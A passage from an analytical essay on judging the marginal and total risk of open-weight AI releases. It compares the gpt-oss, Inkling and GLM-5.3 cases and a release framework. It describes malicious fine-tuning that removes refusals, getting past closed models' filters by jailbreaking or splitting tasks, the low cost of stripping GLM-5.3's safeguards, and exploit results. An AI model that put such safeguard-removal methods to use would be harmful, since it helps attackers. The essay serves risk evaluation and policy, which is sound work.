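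A comparison from law fits redundant harms more closely. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that protecting the worker at that mine alone would have changed nothing, so each owner's marginal contribution is zero. But the owners together caused the death, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold every one of them liable.

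Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Meta's threshold applies much the same test to a model. But some legal systems abandon the test when several parties contribute to one injury, so a court might not accept a developer's excuse that a competitor's product was also weak. Williams and colleagues add that a company may be in a worse position if it recognises a risk, installs protections and later weakens them, because it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

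The asbestos case applies to open weights only when attackers use the open model, alone or with other models. The worker breathed asbestos at every mine. If an attacker uses only a closed agent, an available open model contributed nothing to the attack, and its developer is like the owner of a mine where the worker was never employed. When attackers do use the open model, the case supports holding its developer responsible for those attacks, even if the attackers could have used something else.

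### Reporting added and total risk together

One proposed remedy is to report both figures, so that a small increase can't hide a large total. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. Together, the two figures suggest different actions:

| | Release adds little | Release adds a lot |
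|---|---|---|
| **Total risk acceptable** | Release | Release only if the benefits justify the added harm |
| **Total risk unacceptable** | Tighten the closed services; the release is in dispute | Withhold |

Reporting both the total and the marginal risk would settle the easy cases and show which ones are hard. If a compliant closed agent accounts for most of the danger, the total would show that and draw attention to the company that can fix the agent. Reporting only the marginal risk would give that company a reason not to fix it.

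The remedy would also reveal the gradual rise in the 5% example. With a ceiling of 125 units, the first four releases would bring harm to about 122, and the fifth would exceed it. But the fifth developer would be refused an increase that the first four were allowed, so every developer would have a reason to release early. A fairer rule would make all developers reduce their share of the harm. Closed providers could do this by tightening their filters, but developers of open models could not, because they no longer control the weights. Most of the reduction would therefore fall on closed providers and on defenders.

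Measuring total risk is harder than measuring an increase in it. Williams and colleagues note that there is little data for estimating total risk because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Even for ordinary cybercrime, the estimate described earlier runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, a range far too wide for enforcing a ceiling of 25%.

Experiments could provide a partial substitute. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. A developer could extend such a study to three groups: one with only 2023 tools, one with the most helpful agent now available, and one with the new model. In the novice example, the study would find increases of nine points and one point. It wouldn't require an estimate of worldwide harm, but it also wouldn't measure how many people would attempt the attack or how much damage they would do.

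Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports that, the company says, quantify risk across all its deployed models. According to Mowshowitz, the reports are meant to disclose a model's absolute risk candidly, even when its marginal risk is small because competitors' models are just as dangerous. GovAI considers the reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

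A report on one company's models also can't show the total across all companies. Adding up several companies' reports would count attackers more than once if they could use more than one company's models, and would miss attacks that need two models together. Someone with access to all the companies' evidence would have to estimate the total, and a body with authority over them would have to set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack criteria for judging combined risk or leave them implicit. Until such criteria exist, a developer could publish both figures and still treat a small increase as enough reason to release.

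## How release decisions have used the comparison

Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai each released open-weight models and published comparisons with existing models. OpenAI and Z.ai compared capabilities, while Thinking Machines Lab asked what its model would add to the open models already available. None of the three based its public case for release on the weak refusals of closed agents.

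### gpt-oss: training a model to do harm before releasing it

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the published version, not what an attacker could turn it into.

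The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

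For biology, the researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on public and private datasets. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They therefore had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors into real procedures, and trained gpt-oss to spot the errors.

For hacking, the researchers used 264 puzzles from security contests, in which the solver breaks into a vulnerable program or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with security tools and could search the web, apart from sites that gave away the answers. The researchers kept the professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks for the final test.

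They compared the result with o3 in both fields. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
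| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

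The written questions show why the researchers did not rely on refusal rates. The model as released scored zero on them because it refused to answer. After the malicious training, it scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human experts.

The hacking training barely helped. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system.

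OpenAI had also removed about half of the material from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, with no visible effect. OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction and had similar general abilities, did no better than gpt-oss on the biology tests after researchers had removed its refusals too.

### Two uses of o3 as a baseline

In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3 that does not refuse requests and was not available to the public. It stood in for what an attacker might get from the public version by jailbreaking it or splitting a task into harmless parts.

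This estimate of marginal risk favors the open release because it sets both r and d from the earlier illustration to zero.

But the comparison with o3 was also meant to show whether the open model reached OpenAI's "High" level of dangerous capability, and for that purpose removing the refusals was right. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below that level, so a model that scores below o3 even after malicious training probably does too. This argument is about total capability, so it would hold even if o3 had refused every harmful request.

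Comparing gpt-oss with o3 also kept it from looking safer merely because OpenAI had released something more dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent, a more capable closed product, as having High capability in biology, and gpt-oss would probably have looked even less risky next to that product.

For the hacking tests, the researchers used the public version of o3. It refused only 0.7% of the time, so they saw no need for a version without refusals. This was the study's only use of a closed agent's low refusal rate, and it was not a reason to release. The tasks were contest puzzles and simulated networks that a security student might attempt, so agreeing to do them is hardly a safety failure.

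The case for low marginal risk therefore depended mainly on the comparison with other open models. That comparison tended to make gpt-oss look riskier, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models for harm and most of them had no browser. When the released version of gpt-oss was tested without browsing, at least one existing open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

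Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but that its marginal risk was small. They write that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. For example, their hacking puzzles included no unknown flaws in real software, and their agents used fairly simple tools. They also warn that risk could build up gradually over successive open releases.

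### Inkling: existing open models as the baseline

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, explains how the American AI company decided to release Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

This baseline excludes closed agents. If a closed agent helped with an attack that no existing open model could manage, the company could not cite that to justify releasing a new open model that could help with it. By this measure, a new model that only matches existing open models adds little risk, however dangerous those models are.

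Thinking Machines Lab tested the models in three ways. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it in realistic settings, and harmful requests in 17 languages with text, images and audio. To test agentic refusal, the lab also gave the models tools and observed how they responded to harmful requests. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which checked whether it would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fine-tuning study estimated the worst an attacker could get out of the model.

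In the company's own tests, both models gave results in line with those of other open-weight models. That is weak reassurance about agentic misuse, because the open models of the time included GLM-5.2, which refused none of the exploit tasks that CAISI gave it. A new model could match it by complying just as readily. The criticism of comparisons with closed agents in the weak-baseline reading applies equally to comparisons with open ones.

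The company did not treat the comparison as enough, writing that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, customisability or accessibility might make harmful capabilities easier to use. In the illustration, these features could leave the success rate unchanged but raise either of two quantities that a capability score would not measure: f, the share of attackers who switch, or E, the harm from people who would not have used a closed service.

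Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights after judging that the model was unlikely to add material risk. For more capable models, it proposes opening access in stages, for example by offering a monitored service first and then fine-tuning on its own servers. At each stage, it would also assess whether defenders are ready. It notes that a model held back today may become safe to publish once defences improve.

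The same test, "no worse than existing open models", allowed more dangerous releases in July 2026 than it would have a year earlier. In August 2025, neither o3 nor the maliciously trained gpt-oss could complete a simulated network attack without hints. By the end of July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack in one of ten tries. The simulated networks were different, so the results do not measure the change precisely, but the existing open models had clearly become more dangerous.

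### GLM-5.3: an 11-day delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 to its security partners and the public on August 14, 2026, it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

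Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days before its own deadline, as noze's *GLM-5.3* reports. Anyone could then get the capabilities that Z.ai had limited to its partners 11 days earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for writing exploits.

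The safeguards also changed when Z.ai released the weights. The company had said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

*GLM-5.3*, the model card that Z.ai published with the weights, compares the model with competing open and closed models. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

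| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (six-hour limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

In the table, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so existing open models could not already provide the same help. This gives little support to the view that the release added almost nothing. GLM-5.3 advanced the frontier of dangerous capability among open models, by the standard Thinking Machines Lab applied to Inkling.

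The closed models scored much higher on exploits, but the public may not have had access to that ability. Z.ai's card attributes the Anthropic scores to Fable 5, which is publicly available. The journalists Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5, a version that lacks the hacking safeguards and that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 seems more likely, because Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block exploit development. If so, an ordinary attacker could not have got that level of help from Anthropic, and the exploit score does not belong in the baseline.

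The model card reports no refusal rates and no tests of a copy with its refusals removed. Z.ai may have run such tests during the delay, but its published comparison covers only capability. Z.ai publicly argued for release on defensive grounds, writing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai launched the model alongside a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them as critical or high. These are real benefits, but they have to be weighed against the added risk and do not show that it is small.

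### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the main results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, each model had to take full control of programs from open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none.

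Anthropic also tried a more realistic task. One researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Matching a closed model usually makes an open release look redundant, but matching Mythos Preview suggests the reverse, because Anthropic had never offered that model to the general public. Attackers without access to it gained an ability they could not have bought, so comparing the two models' capabilities is almost no help in judging how much risk the release added from those attackers.

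Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, but they probably give the safeguards too much weight. Stronger refusal training might have stopped casual users, but Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. For anyone willing to pay that, most of the increase comes from publishing such capable weights at all, and better refusal training would not have changed it much.

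Nvidia, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells the chips that open models run on. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models.

Other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a September 17 assessment in which CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October, Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

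Less independent evidence supports the claim that Claude's safeguards hold where GLM-5.3's fail. Saebo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request for an exploit, which agrees with Anthropic's account, but they did not try hard to get around the filters.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their joint framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues set three levels of scrutiny, depending on how a model compares with the best closed ones:

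- **Above the best closed models:** the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- **Level with them:** standard tests and shared safety guidance.
- **Well below them:** simpler tests and self-regulation by developers and users.

The framework doesn't always make clear which version of the closed model to use. If the comparison uses raw capability, an open model may count as well below the frontier even when every more capable closed model is unavailable or heavily filtered. The open model would then get the lightest scrutiny while giving attackers more help than any service they can use. The levels of scrutiny should follow the rule that Tse and colleagues apply elsewhere, judging closed models as deployed and open models at their worst.

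Weak refusal in closed agents would matter under that rule, but it would not settle the decision. The framework calls for lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones because more kinds of people can use and modify open models and the developer cannot intervene.

Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, and Z.ai's models illustrate why. Within about two months of releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had turned it into GLM-5.3 and more than doubled its ExploitBench score, so the original score greatly understated how capable those weights could become. A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking and gained almost nothing, so a failed attempt at malicious training may give only temporary reassurance.

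Under the framework, developers should therefore repeat the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. They should also review whether the total risk from successive releases has grown enough to require a stricter threshold. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only outside measures remain, such as stronger defences against attacks.

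Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but in the end anyone could download the full weights. Under the framework, full release requires that the remaining risk be broadly acceptable even for copies that somebody has maliciously fine-tuned. Tse and colleagues describe the order in which Z.ai widened access but give no test results for such a copy. Z.ai is also one of the framework's two creators, so its approval of the GLM-5.3 release is not independent.

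### How the two readings would judge each case

| Case | Low-marginal-risk reading | Weak-baseline reading |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Release. Other open models were close in ability and o3 was mostly ahead, though nobody measured how often the public o3 helped with biological threats. | Release may be acceptable because the modified model stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold. Compliance by o3 is no reason to release. |
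| Inkling | Release. Attackers could already get similar help from other open models, so closed agents make little difference. | Unclear. Similarity to other open models does not show that the total risk is acceptable. |
| GLM-5.3 | Doubtful. The closed models that matched or beat it at writing exploits were largely restricted or filtered. | Withhold the weights, at least until defenders have had more time. |
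| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | Accept the marginal comparison, provided that it uses closed services as attackers can actually reach them. | Accept the lower thresholds for open models and the review of total risk. |

The readings differ less over these cases than their general principles suggest. For gpt-oss, they could support the same decision for different reasons. For GLM-5.3, even the low-marginal-risk reading only weakly supports the release, because that reading depends on there being a closed agent that is both capable and compliant.

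The best candidate is GPT-5.6 Terra, but GLM-5.3 and the other open models in CyberDualEval completed roughly one and a half times as many of the risky requests as it did. A supporter of release could argue that this increase is moderate and that the benefits to defenders outweigh it, but that is a weaker claim than saying the release changes nothing.

### What nobody measured

The biggest gap in the comparison is that none of the three developers published a test of how often closed agents, with their public safeguards running, complete realistic harmful tasks that the open model can also complete. OpenAI came closest by testing the public version of o3 on hacking, but only with puzzles and simulated networks. CyberDualEval provides part of this comparison for GLM-5.3, but it did not remove the model's refusals, and its results came too late to inform the release.

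A fuller test would give the same tasks to three setups: a hosted agent that testers try to jailbreak, an open agent with its refusals removed, and the two working together. Wallace and colleagues mention that attackers could combine gpt-oss with other models, but they did not test this. The provider would also have to apply its normal monitoring and bans to the hosted accounts, since a test on an exempt account would not measure d.

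Laboratory tests cannot show how many attackers would switch to the open model or start using AI because of it. Axios reports that in the week of GLM-5.3's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Some attackers evidently choose open tools, but the report does not show what those attackers would have used otherwise, and an open-source agent program can also run on a closed model.

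Evidence collected after a release is just as limited. GLM-5.3's download page shows about 410,000 downloads in one month and lists 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. These figures show that the weights spread quickly, but not how many people use them or for what. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and dangerous modified versions on public websites. These signs could reveal new kinds of misuse, but not an attacker who downloads the weights once and runs them privately.
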